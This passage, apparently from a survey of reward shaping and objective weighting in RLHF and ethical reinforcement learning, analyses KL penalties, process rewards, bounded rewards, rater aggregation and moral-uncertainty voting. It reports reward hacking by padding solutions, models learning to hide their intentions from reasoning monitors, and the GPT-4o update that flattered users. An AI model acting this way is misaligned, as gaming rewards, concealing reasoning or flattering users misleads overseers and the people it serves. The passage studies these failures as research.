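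| Length penalty | Usually part of the objective | No |
| Format reward | Either | No, but it does no harm if the format costs nothing |
| Scores for steps, added up | A hint, if only the final answer counts | No |
| Changes in a potential from step to step | A hint | Yes, if the potential is zero at the end |
| Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness | Part of the objective | No |
| One final score spread over the tokens | Neither, since it redistributes the reward | Yes, with its own proof |

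The most common addition in RLHF is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each token, the training program subtracts η × log(π/π_ref) from the reward, where π is the probability the model now gives the token and π_ref is the probability the starting model gave it. Summed over each answer and averaged over the model's answers, the log terms equal the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under the combined reward gives an answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/η), where r(y) is the answer's reward before the penalty.

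Suppose the starting model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives B. With η = 1 it gives B about 40% of the time, and with η = 0.1 nearly always. η therefore sets the trade-off between a higher score and staying close to the starting model. Staying close makes sense because the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it has seen. Miao and colleagues object that penalising every token restricts the search for better answers. They found that hacked answers are outliers in their own reward model's internal representation, and they penalise distance in that representation instead.

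Length penalties also change the total reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. If a model is right 90% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 95% of the time with 3,000, the short answers earn 0.70 on average and the long ones 0.65. With this penalty, the developer gives up five percentage points of accuracy to save 1,000 tokens per answer. That tradeoff may be sensible, since long answers cost money.

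Yang and colleagues describe several designs for discouraging long answers. ThinkPrune gives no reward to an answer over a length limit, even if it is correct, and lowers the limit between rounds. DAPO's penalty grows with the number of tokens over the limit. LEASH raises its penalty when answers exceed a target length and lowers it when they fall short, so the trade-off between correctness and length changes during training. A discount factor below 1 has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. At γ = 0.999, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.82 at the start of a 200-token answer and 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token answer.

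A format reward gives the model a bonus for laying out its answer as instructed, which also helps a program find and check the answer. If the model can use the format without becoming less accurate, some policy maximizes both accuracy and the format reward, and the bonus does no harm. But if the format lowers accuracy from 60% to 55%, using it still raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.65, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the format.

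### Rewards for single steps

Checking only the final answer cannot show which step of a long solution went wrong. A *process reward model* scores each step, while an *outcome reward model* scores the whole answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes step scores that measure whether a step is correct from those that measure how likely it is to lead to a correct answer.

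The distinction matters when the scores become rewards. Suppose a solution earns 1 for a correct answer plus the sum of its step scores, and every sound step scores 0.9. Five sound steps add 4.5 and ten add 9, so the model gains more by padding a solution with five extra steps than by getting the answer right. The robot that shuttled for its bonus exploited the same kind of flaw. Yang and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues identified summing the scores as a main cause of hacking with process rewards. Cheng and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by using the lowest remaining step score instead. Extra sound steps cannot raise a minimum, but no theorem shows that this rule keeps the best policy.

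An estimate of the chance of success can serve as a potential. If the estimate is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first step and 0.9 after the second, the model earns 0.2 for each step and loses 0.9 at the end. The total is −0.5, as it would be for any other sequence of steps, so adding unnecessary steps doesn't increase it.

Step scores are more clearly useful for choosing among finished solutions than for training. Liu and colleagues conclude that in reinforcement learning, outcome rewards can work better than process rewards, whose noisier scores may lead to severe reward hacking. The scores are noisy partly because it is expensive to have people label each step. A common substitute is to have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and count the successes, but according to Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that this often yields worse labels than human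 annotation.

A developer may also want sound reasoning for its own sake, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The step scores are then part of the objective, and there is no reason to want them to cancel. However, Yang and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which heavy penalties for undesirable reasoning taught models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text.

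### Spreading one score over the tokens

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to give earlier feedback without scoring individual steps. When a reward model processes an answer, it computes *attention weights*, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's calculation. The method divides the final score among the tokens in proportion to these weights. If a three-token answer scores 8 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the tokens receive 0.8, 4.8 and 2.4.

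Their proof that this preserves the best policy treats the rewards as potential-based. The potential of a partial answer is the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far. That share reaches 1 at the last token, so the potential of the finished answer is its full score. The 1999 theorem requires end states to have zero potential, so it does not prove the result on its own.

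The conclusion is still correct, but for a simpler reason. In the version the proof covers, the model receives both the spread-out rewards and the original final score, so each answer's total is exactly twice its score and the ranking stays the same. The proof leaves out the drift penalty, and doubling the total would halve that penalty's weight relative to the score. Chan and colleagues avoid this in practice by mixing the two rewards so that the total stays equal to the original score.

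They compared weighting the score by attention with ordinary RLHF and with spreading the score evenly across tokens. In the first task, GPT-2, a small and by then old model, had to write positive film reviews. Average reward during training was 8.32 with attention weights, 7.21 with ordinary RLHF and 6.60 with even spreading. Attention weighting reached ordinary RLHF's best level in fewer than half as many steps. On summaries the gain was slight, 9.18 against 9.03. When they required longer reviews, ordinary RLHF often became unstable, while even spreading stayed stable although it adds no information about which tokens matter.

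In a third task, Chan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer requests. An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary RLHF model 69% of the time. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that it is limited evidence about much larger training runs. They also warn that a method that raises the score faster could make reward hacking worse. They saw no sign of this but did not study it fully.

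Attention weights only roughly indicate which tokens contributed to the score. Each token's share also has the same sign as the total, so a bad passage in a good answer gets positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) instead distributes the score using Shapley values from cooperative game theory, which credit each piece of text with its average marginal contribution.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to the turns of a conversation. The potential is zero before the first turn and after the last one, so the added terms sum to zero over the conversation. If the conversation's reward is 1 and the potential has risen to 0.6 before the last turn, the earlier turns receive 0.6 in total and the last turn receives 0.4.

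### A learned term and its claim to invariance

A similar claim fails for MeRLa, a method for learning the shaping term. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) proposes using a small neural network that reads the prompt and the finished answer and outputs one number. The training program multiplies this number by 0.3 and adds the result to the reward model's score. Chu first trains the network on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from 64 auxiliary tasks, then freezes it and starts reinforcement learning.

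Chu states that the method keeps the best policy because the added number Φ(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y, is a sum of potential differences over the tokens:

Φ(x, y) = Σ [γφ(x, text after token t) − φ(x, text before token t)]

With γ = 1, the sum reduces to φ(x, finished answer) − φ(x, no text). This difference can depend on the policy, because the policy writes the finished answer. Chu's proof sketch also reduces the sum to the first and last states, but concludes that it does not depend on the policy. The proof would need φ to be zero for every finished answer, which Chu does not require.

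Suppose two answers to one prompt score 2.0 and 1.8 on the reward model, and the network scores them 0 and 1. With the weight of 0.3, their totals are 2.0 and 2.1, so the second answer now ranks higher. The added term nevertheless has Chu's form, with φ equal to 1 for the finished second answer and 0 everywhere else. Any score for whole answers fits the formula in the same way, with or without discounting.

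Chu also trains the network with a *conservation loss* that penalises departures from the formula. Chu acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only when this loss is zero, and it ended at 0.0034. But every possible score fits the formula, so even a loss of zero would not guarantee anything.

Setting φ to zero for finished answers would fix the proof but make the method useless. The network's number is added all at once, with the final score, so it would then be the same for every answer to a prompt. Chu's main experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. A constant would cancel out of that comparison, so MeRLa can help only by changing how answers rank.

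It does appear to help. Chu trained Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and averaged three runs per method.

| Test | GRPO alone | DAPO, the strongest alternative | GRPO with MeRLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 84.3% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| MT-Bench, conversation score | 8.58 | 8.81 | 9.14 |
| MATH, correct answers | 44.5% | 47.8% | 53.4% |
| IFEval, instructions followed | 74.8% | 77.3% | 81.2% |

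The network had learned from preference pairs to separate good answers from bad ones, so it plausibly corrected some of the reward model's mistakes. If so, it improved the objective rather than providing a hint that leaves the objective unchanged. The comparison does not show whether the same extra training would have helped as much inside the reward model. Chu also claims that the method cannot lower expected performance because it preserves the optimum. Even a valid proof that it preserves the optimum would not establish this, since a misleading potential can slow learning for as long as training lasts.

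### Bounded rewards against over-optimisation

Rather than adding a term, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, transform the reward model's score. They subtract the score of a reference answer from the starting model and pass the difference through an S-shaped curve:

new reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the new reward is the predicted chance, between 0 and 1, that a rater would prefer the answer to the reference. Raising the answer's score from 0 to 3 points above the reference adds about 0.45 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.045.

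The transformation's curve always rises, so the highest-scoring answer to a prompt is still the best one. Without a drift penalty, the best policy therefore stays the same, which is of little benefit here because the highest-scoring answer may be a hacked one. The transformation is useful because it weakens the incentive to keep pursuing that answer. With a drift penalty, it also changes the best policy, since a small gain near the top of the curve no longer justifies moving further from the starting model.

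Fu and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using about 33,000 training examples and the learning algorithm PPO. Their reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They trained for one pass through the data, and another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

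| Training reward | Win rate against the starting model | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Fu and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

When the score was left unchanged, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. In separate runs, a fixed ceiling on the score helped, and so did raising the weight of the drift penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. Clipping also limits the reward, but its limits follow the running average, so they can rise with an inflated score.

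Fu and colleagues also used a second dataset and larger models. Under PPO with the unchanged score, the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell to zero, while training with the bounded reward was stable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did not collapse with either reward. To check the automatic judge, two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of answers by hand. They preferred the trained model's answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the judge's 68.5%.

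The large gap in the table exaggerates the benefit for a developer who knows when to stop training. Fu and colleagues report that their method does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the stopping point matters less. The effect was also smaller with GRPO, which has no separate network for estimating values. This supports their explanation that very large rewards disrupt that network. Their theorem on the variance of the return adds little, because the bound is a million at their discount factor of 0.999.

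### Adding users' approval

Even when a score is bounded, developers must decide how much it should count against other scores. They may train one reward model on judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of harmlessness. According to Yang and colleagues, developers typically combine such aims in a fixed weighted sum. Suppose a full answer to a risky request scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −1 and 1. If helpfulness has a weight of 1, the refusal has the higher total once the weight on harmlessness exceeds 4/3.

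Giving helpfulness and harmlessness scores equal weight would not make the combined reward neutral. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores reflects the share of raters who prefer one to the other. If 90% of raters find one answer more helpful, and 60% find the other less harmful, the gaps are 2.2 and 0.4. Equal weights then favour the more helpful answer only because more raters agreed about helpfulness. That agreement does not determine whether avoiding the minor harm is worth accepting a less helpful answer.

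A new term can also disrupt a working balance between existing ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

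The weight on an added reward term can lead training to favour flattery over candour without anyone deciding that flattery is worth more. Suppose the existing reward favours a candid answer by 1 point and the users' ratings favour a flattering answer by 3. In the weighted sum, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points if the ratings have a weight of 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points if the weight is 0.4.

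OpenAI did not publish its weights, and the update contained other changes, including new data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. The company thought that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have caused the problem, so its account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Offline evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and the release checks included no test for sycophancy. The users' approval was poor evidence against sycophancy, because the new reward had trained the model to win that approval.

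### One score for raters who disagree

Even a single reward model contains trade-offs, because the people who supply its data want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed how this disagreement affects the reward model. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data *hidden context*, such as the rater's income or political views, or whether the rater was asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

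Their main result is that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule, when there is plenty of data and the comparisons are spread evenly over the answers. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the alternatives.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

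| Answer | Share who prefer it to the other two | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% to B, 60% to C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% to A, 100% to C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% to A, 0% to B | 20% | 0 |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. A would have won if the developer had left C out of the comparisons, so the choice between A and B depends on an answer that nobody ranks first. B might be a reasonable compromise, since no rater puts it last, but the developer never chose a rule that favours compromises.

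Borda count also does not measure how much each person cares. The scores would be the same whether A slightly annoyed the 40 raters or seriously harmed them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the resulting ranking can therefore differ from a ranking by average benefit. Adding more raters of the same kinds would not remove the difference, because it comes from merging the groups.

One proposal is for the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people may disagree about the answer, and the training program can then avoid answers that some of them would rate very badly. In a test on judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, this approach made models less vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training. PURM, a related method described by Yang and colleagues, also learns a distribution of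 rewards. Either method can reveal disagreement, but someone still has to decide how cautiously training should treat it.

### Weights in a rubric

A *rubric* puts some of these choices in writing by listing criteria for a good answer and giving each a number of points. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets. HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Developers can also use this kind of scoring as a training reward.

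Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 3 for explaining the uncertainty and 2 for plain language, and subtracts 4 for causing needless alarm. An answer that advises emergency care in alarming terms gets 6. A calm, clear answer that explains the uncertainty but omits the advice gets 5. In this rubric, advising emergency care counts two and a half times as much as avoiding needless alarm. A physician who disagrees can point to the weight they think is wrong, which would be much harder with a reward model trained on thousands of pairwise choices.

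The score is still a weighted sum of points, and writing the points down does not justify them. If two physicians want different penalties for alarm, the rubric makes the disagreement visible but does not resolve it. Some of the judgment also remains hidden, because the language model that applies the rubric has to classify warnings as needless alarm or not. Yang and colleagues warn that language models used as judges can favour longer answers, or an answer because of its position in a pair. A model trained on the rubric could learn to satisfy a criterion as the judge applies it, instead of as the physicians meant it.

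## Shaping used on purpose to teach moral behaviour

Designers intended most of the added terms discussed so far as hints, and any change in the best policy was a side effect. Some researchers add a moral term specifically to change the best policy, so policy invariance would defeat their purpose.

For example, Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, place a simulated robot in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid and some milk in the opposite corner. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 20 at the milk, so all 48,620 shortest routes are equally good. The reward doesn't depend on the 16 babies who are also on the floor. A potential-based term would leave all these routes equally good, however many babies the robot runs over. The added term can teach the robot to go around babies only if it ranks some of these routes below others.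 Although Wu and Lin call their method *ethics shaping*, the term is part of the objective.

### Learning morals from ordinary behaviour

Wu and Lin want to spare designers the work of listing every moral rule. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so records of people jogging or shopping could help teach a robot that fetches milk. From these records, their method estimates how likely a person is to take each action in each state. It then compares these probabilities with the agent's own and changes the reward in two cases:

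- If people almost never take an action and the agent takes it more often than they do, the agent gets a penalty for it.
- If people usually take an action and the agent takes it less often, the agent gets a bonus for it.

The size of the penalty or bonus is the KL divergence between the two policies in that state, multiplied by a weight. Suppose people run over a baby in their path 5% of the time, and the agent does so half the time. The divergence is 0.83, so with a weight of 10 the penalty is 8.3. When the agent's rate falls to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.2, and below 5% there is no penalty. The added reward depends on what the agent has already learned, as the trainers' praise did in the dog experiments.

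Five of the babies were crying, and the robot could comfort them by moving to their squares. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to run over fewer quiet babies, comfort more crying ones, and reach the milk about as quickly as before. It comforted more babies than the people in the data did, because those people helped only when they happened to be next to a crying baby, while the robot could plan a route to several.

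In one driving task, ethics shaping reduced the number of injured cats that the car hit, without significantly changing its collisions with other cars. In another, ethics shaping led the car to pick up more elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, but slightly reduced its task reward.

Wu and Lin simulated the people in these experiments, generating their behaviour from random movement and a few rules. The results therefore show that the method can recover a moral rule from data, but not that real records contain good rules. In the first driving task, the rules put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions. Many people would reverse that order, and the method cannot determine which order is right. Wu and Lin also tuned the weights on penalties and bonuses for the best performance.

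The method also treats common behaviour as right and rare behaviour as wrong. If most recorded drivers speed, the agent could get a bonus for speeding. Wu and Lin recommend collecting data from people with many different goals. This would reduce the influence of habits specific to one activity, but not of habits that nearly everyone shares.

### Re-ranking actions instead of adding reward

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues use a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus badly. The classifier takes a description of an action and scores how well the action fits social norms and how badly it violates them. The difference between the two scores is the action's approval score.

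They compared three ways of using these scores. Two multiply the task reward, one by the first score alone and the other by the approval. The third leaves the reward unchanged and re-ranks the agent's options before it picks an action, by multiplying the policy's score for each option by the classifier's approval. Unlike the advice in PIES, this influence does not fade.

One test took place in a simulated post office, where the agent earned reward for stamping forms. Each time it helped a customer or colleague, one form stopped counting. Agents trained on the task reward alone almost never helped. Neither did agents whose task reward was multiplied by approval, probably because helping earns no task reward and multiplying zero by any approval still gives zero. The re-ranking agent helped far more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score. A designer can adjust this trade-off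 by scaling the classifier's output, so re-ranking also weighs task reward against moral behaviour, although it adds no reward.

Multiplying the reward worked better when the moral choice was part of the task. In a bank robbery scenario, a superhero could take a short route that involved beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or a longer, peaceful one. Agents trained on the task reward alone preferred the violent route, while those trained with a multiplied reward almost always took the peaceful one. The re-ranking agent also favoured the peaceful route, but less consistently.

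The published re-ranking formula has a flaw when an action's score is negative. An action with a score of −2 and an approval of −1 gets a new score of +2, so the classifier's disapproval makes the action more likely.

The classifier was also unreliable. On average, it rated avoiding a team meeting more favourably than joining it, and it rated walking south unfavourably. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and one set of descriptions led an agent to mix violent and peaceful actions in the robbery. Al Nahian and colleagues caution that the comic reflects Western norms, and that norms change over time.

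### The smallest weight that makes ethics pay

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) ask the designer to specify a moral value as a set of norms, which require, permit or forbid actions, and a rating from −1 to 1 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy each action is. The ethical reward subtracts 1 for each broken norm and adds the ratings of praiseworthy actions. A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as possible.

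The *ethical embedding* method multiplies the ethical reward by a weight w and adds it to the task reward. It calculates the smallest w above which every optimal policy is ethical and does the task as well as any ethical policy can.

Suppose one policy earns 10 on the task and 0 on ethics, and another earns 7 and 1. If the ethics score has weight w, their totals are 10 and 7 + w, so the ethical policy has the higher total only if w is greater than 3. If w is exactly 3, the two tie and the agent could learn either.

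With more policies, the method first finds those that are best for at least one positive weight. From these, it takes the two with the highest ethical returns and calculates the weight above which the more ethical one has the higher total. Skipping the first step could give a weight that is too low. Suppose a third policy scores 7.2 on the task and 0.9 on ethics. Comparing it with the ethical policy gives a threshold of 2, but at w = 2.5 the unethical policy still has the highest total, with 10 against 9.5 for the ethical policy and 9.45 for the third. The first step removes the third policy because it is not the best at any weight.

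Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this on a game about civility. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside and risk hitting someone, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. It gets a reward of 20 for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Weights at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
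| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from solving 0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w. With a weight of 7.1, a Q-learning agent learned to use the bin.

The minimum weight depends on how much reward the unethical policy earns, not on how important civility is. If that policy earned 20 instead of 10 in the simple example, the weight would have to exceed 13, although the moral difference between the policies would be the same. A weight that works in one environment may therefore fail in another where bad behaviour earns more reward.

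Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists in any finite environment where at least one policy is ethical by their definition. The proof assumes that people have already agreed on the moral value and on its priority over the task. Suppose the third policy earned 9 on the task and 0.9 on ethics. The weight would have to exceed 20 to make the agent give up 2 points of task reward for the last 0.1 of ethics. The method rules out the third policy, even though some people would consider it a sensible compromise.

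The method also assumes that the norms never conflict. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set aside moral dilemmas, following Stuart Russell's argument that a machine can do no more harm than a person when there are good arguments for every option. But the ethical reward still trades norms off against each other, since the 1 point gained for using the bin cancels the 1 point lost for hitting someone. This is harmless as long as some policy can earn all the available praise without breaking a norm. If no policy can, an agent could offset the penalty for hurting someone by doing good deeds.

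### Moral reasons and moral scores

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) examines when it makes sense to call a trained agent's behaviour moral. Metanormative theory studies the concepts, such as reasons, that morality shares with other kinds of norms, and it distinguishes an overall verdict from the reasons that contribute to it. Suppose you break a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why you owe your friend an apology.

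A single ethical reward combines moral reasons into one number. Knoks and Slavkovik object that reasons come in different kinds and are more than numbers to add up. They also distinguish doing the right thing from responding to the right reasons. Someone who donates to a medical charity to look good does the right thing without responding to the right reason, which is that people are dying.

In the civility game, an agent trained with a weight of 7.1 learns to use the bin every time, while with a weight of 6.9 it would learn only to avoid hitting people. In both cases it maximises total reward. The moral term changes which policy has the highest total, but this alone does not show that the agent responds to moral reasons.

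Knoks and Slavkovik favour a separate moral reward function, because it gives "the morally best policy" a definite meaning. They criticise work in which researchers trained Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, using a reward that mixed game points with moral penalties. They see no principled basis for calling that agent's behaviour moral. Ethical embedding does better by this standard because the designer defines the ethical reward separately before adding it to the task reward.

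Knoks and Slavkovik's main assessment of this line of research concerns a later paper by Rodriguez-Soto and others, which ranks several values in a fixed order. They welcome the separate reward for each value because it allows for different kinds of moral reasons. But they object to the fixed order because the relative importance of reasons can vary between situations, so that a promise might sometimes outweigh someone's welfare. They also object to counting "achievement", the agent's success at its own task, as a moral value that can rank above others. The 2022 method avoids the second problem because it always ranks the task below ethics.

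A separate moral reward can still be bad. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a 2016 thought experiment, "Cake or Death", in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The agent can ask before acting. If the answer is killing, it earns a reward of 3 for killing them, which makes killing the best action under its moral reward.

How much the critique matters depends on the agent's job. If people only want a clean street, it may not matter why the agent uses the bin. An agent that has to justify its decisions needs a better reason than "it maximised the reward", which explains very little.

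### Dividing belief between moral theories

Each of the three designs trains the agent on one moral standard. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, try to avoid choosing a single moral theory. They give each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, which could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey. The simplest approach is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results.

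Suppose a runaway trolley is heading towards three people, and the agent can divert it onto a track with one person. A utilitarian theory that counts everyone harmed gives −1 for diverting and −3 for doing nothing. A *deontological* theory, which judges actions by rules, might count only harm the agent causes, giving −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing. If the agent gives both theories equal credence, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −1.5, so the agent diverts it.

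But multiplying all of a theory's scores by 10 does not change its preferences. If the designer does this to the deontological theory, the score for diverting becomes −5.5 and the score for doing nothing stays at −1.5, so the agent does nothing. The designer has avoided choosing a theory but still has to choose how to scale the theories' scores against each other, and there may be no common unit for utilitarian and deontological scores.

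Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want each theory's influence to depend on its credence rather than the scale of its scores. In one of their methods, *Nash voting*, a separate learner represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes for the run, weighted by the theory's credence. When a run contained only one decision, each learner used its whole budget on the action its theory rated highest, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were in danger.

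Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Pushing ranked first under the utilitarian theory, and doing nothing ranked first under the deontological theory. Diverting ranked second under both, but the agents almost never chose it.

*Variance voting* prevents such tactics by calculating the votes directly from each theory's action values. It divides these values by their typical spread over the situations the agent meets, so multiplying all of a theory's values by 10 makes no difference. Suppose the trolley threatens two people in half the cases and ten in the other half, with one person on the other track. The agent diverts the trolley from two people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 86%, and from ten people if it is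 above about 42%. In the experiments, the agent's choices under variance voting depended on the number of people, and it also chose the compromise when the credences were similar.

However, an option that no theory favours can change the result. Suppose the agent can also trigger a disaster, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. This increases the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological scores, which weakens the utilitarian vote on the other options. The credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from ten people rises from about 42% to 78%. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of shift in their experiments, though Nash voting was not affected.

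An unwanted option also changed the winner in the last section's Borda count example. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that such trade-offs are hard to avoid, because a deterministic voting rule that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must always follow the ranking of one voter, or here one theory.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose another way to combine theories, imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest that a common scale may be difficult but not impossible to find, and that researchers could infer one by using experts' judgments about particular cases to set the exchange rate between theories.

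Ecoffet and Lehman also show how to train agents over a wide range of credences, so that a designer can change them later without retraining. Someone still has to choose the credences and write each theory's scores. In the trolley case with the large man, for example, pushing him scores −4 under the deontological theory and diverting the trolley towards two people scores −1, but a deontologist might choose different numbers.

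## Alternatives to a fixed weight, and who decides

Some methods require the designer to make a different value judgment instead of choosing a weight or a credence at the start. That judgment may be easier to make or easier for other people to check.

| Method | What people supply | What it returns | The value choice that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | One objective to maximise and a limit on each of the others | The best policy within the limits | Where to set the limits |
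| Strict priority | An order of objectives | The policy that does best on the first, with later objectives breaking ties | The order |
| Pareto set | The objectives | Every Pareto-optimal policy | Which of these policies to use |
| Questions during training | Examples of good behaviour, then answers to comparisons | One policy that fits the answers | Who answers |

### Limits and strict priorities

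Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger can follow one of three policies. The slow policy takes 60 minutes per trip and crashes once in a million trips. The medium policy takes 45 minutes and crashes twice, and the fast policy takes 40 minutes and crashes ten times. A designer who wants the fastest trips with at most two crashes per million gets the medium policy.

The limit implies a rate for trading passengers' time against crashes, although the designer never writes one down. Moving from fast to medium prevents eight crashes per million trips and adds 5 million minutes of travel, or 625,000 minutes for each crash prevented. Moving from medium to slow would prevent one more crash and add 15 million minutes, which is more than 28 years. The limit therefore leads to the same choice as any weight between 625,000 and 15 million minutes per crash.

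A limit and a weight can lead to different policies when circumstances change. Suppose a new road cuts the slow policy's time to 46 minutes, so preventing the second crash adds only 1 million minutes. With a weight of 5 million minutes per crash, the car would switch to the slow policy, but with the limit it would stay with the medium one, because there is no reward for having fewer crashes than the limit allows. The designer also needs a fallback in case no policy meets the limit.

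*A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes a rule for allocating donor livers that maximises the expected benefit after transplant, within two limits. A patient who is likely to die soon can't be passed over for a marginal or uncertain gain, and a predicted difference between patients can't affect the allocation without enough confidence in the prediction. Someone has to decide what counts as "likely" and "enough", and Lin tested several values of each.

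Designers can also derive weights from constraints. *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* describes a method in which the designer chooses fairness constraints and the criteria for ranking patients, such as waiting time. The method then calculates a point system that nearly maximizes life-years gained within those constraints.

A strict priority for safety would select the slow policy on either road, even if that policy prevented only one crash in a billion trips and added an hour to every trip. The minimum ethical weight from the last section produces a similar priority within a single reward.

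Designers can soften the ordering by putting safety first only up to a threshold. In the 2021 workshop paper *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas object that the right threshold may be impossible to know in advance, and they doubt that people's values drop from top priority to no priority at a single point. With dozens of objectives, almost any action makes at least one slightly worse, so an agent that strictly protects its worst-off objective will usually do nothing.

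One proposed alternative is to pass each objective's score x through a curve before adding the results. One version uses ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses, so losses count for more than equal gains, and large losses for much more. An action that gains 10 on one objective and loses 1 on another scores 2.40 − 1.72 = 0.68, which is better than the 0 for doing nothing. In tests on small grid tasks, agents with this curve learned faster than agents with a thresholded priority.

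Even with the curve, the agent's choice depends on the units the designer uses to measure harm. If the units are half the size, the same loss becomes 2 and the action scores 2.40 − 6.39 = −3.99, so the agent does nothing.

### Choosing from a trade-off curve

In the liver study that Wang describes, researchers left the final choice to policymakers. Wang reports that they simulated seven distribution schemes, each with adjustable settings, using US registry data. The study's companion website, *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019), lists the results for each rule. It gives separate figures for deaths on the waiting list, after removal from it and after transplant, as well as the hours of transport and the share of livers that travel by air. It measures regional differences by how much patients' sickness at transplant varies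 between regions.

Suppose three rules have these results:

| Rule | Deaths per year | Variance in sickness between regions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 |
| B | 1,010 | 6 |
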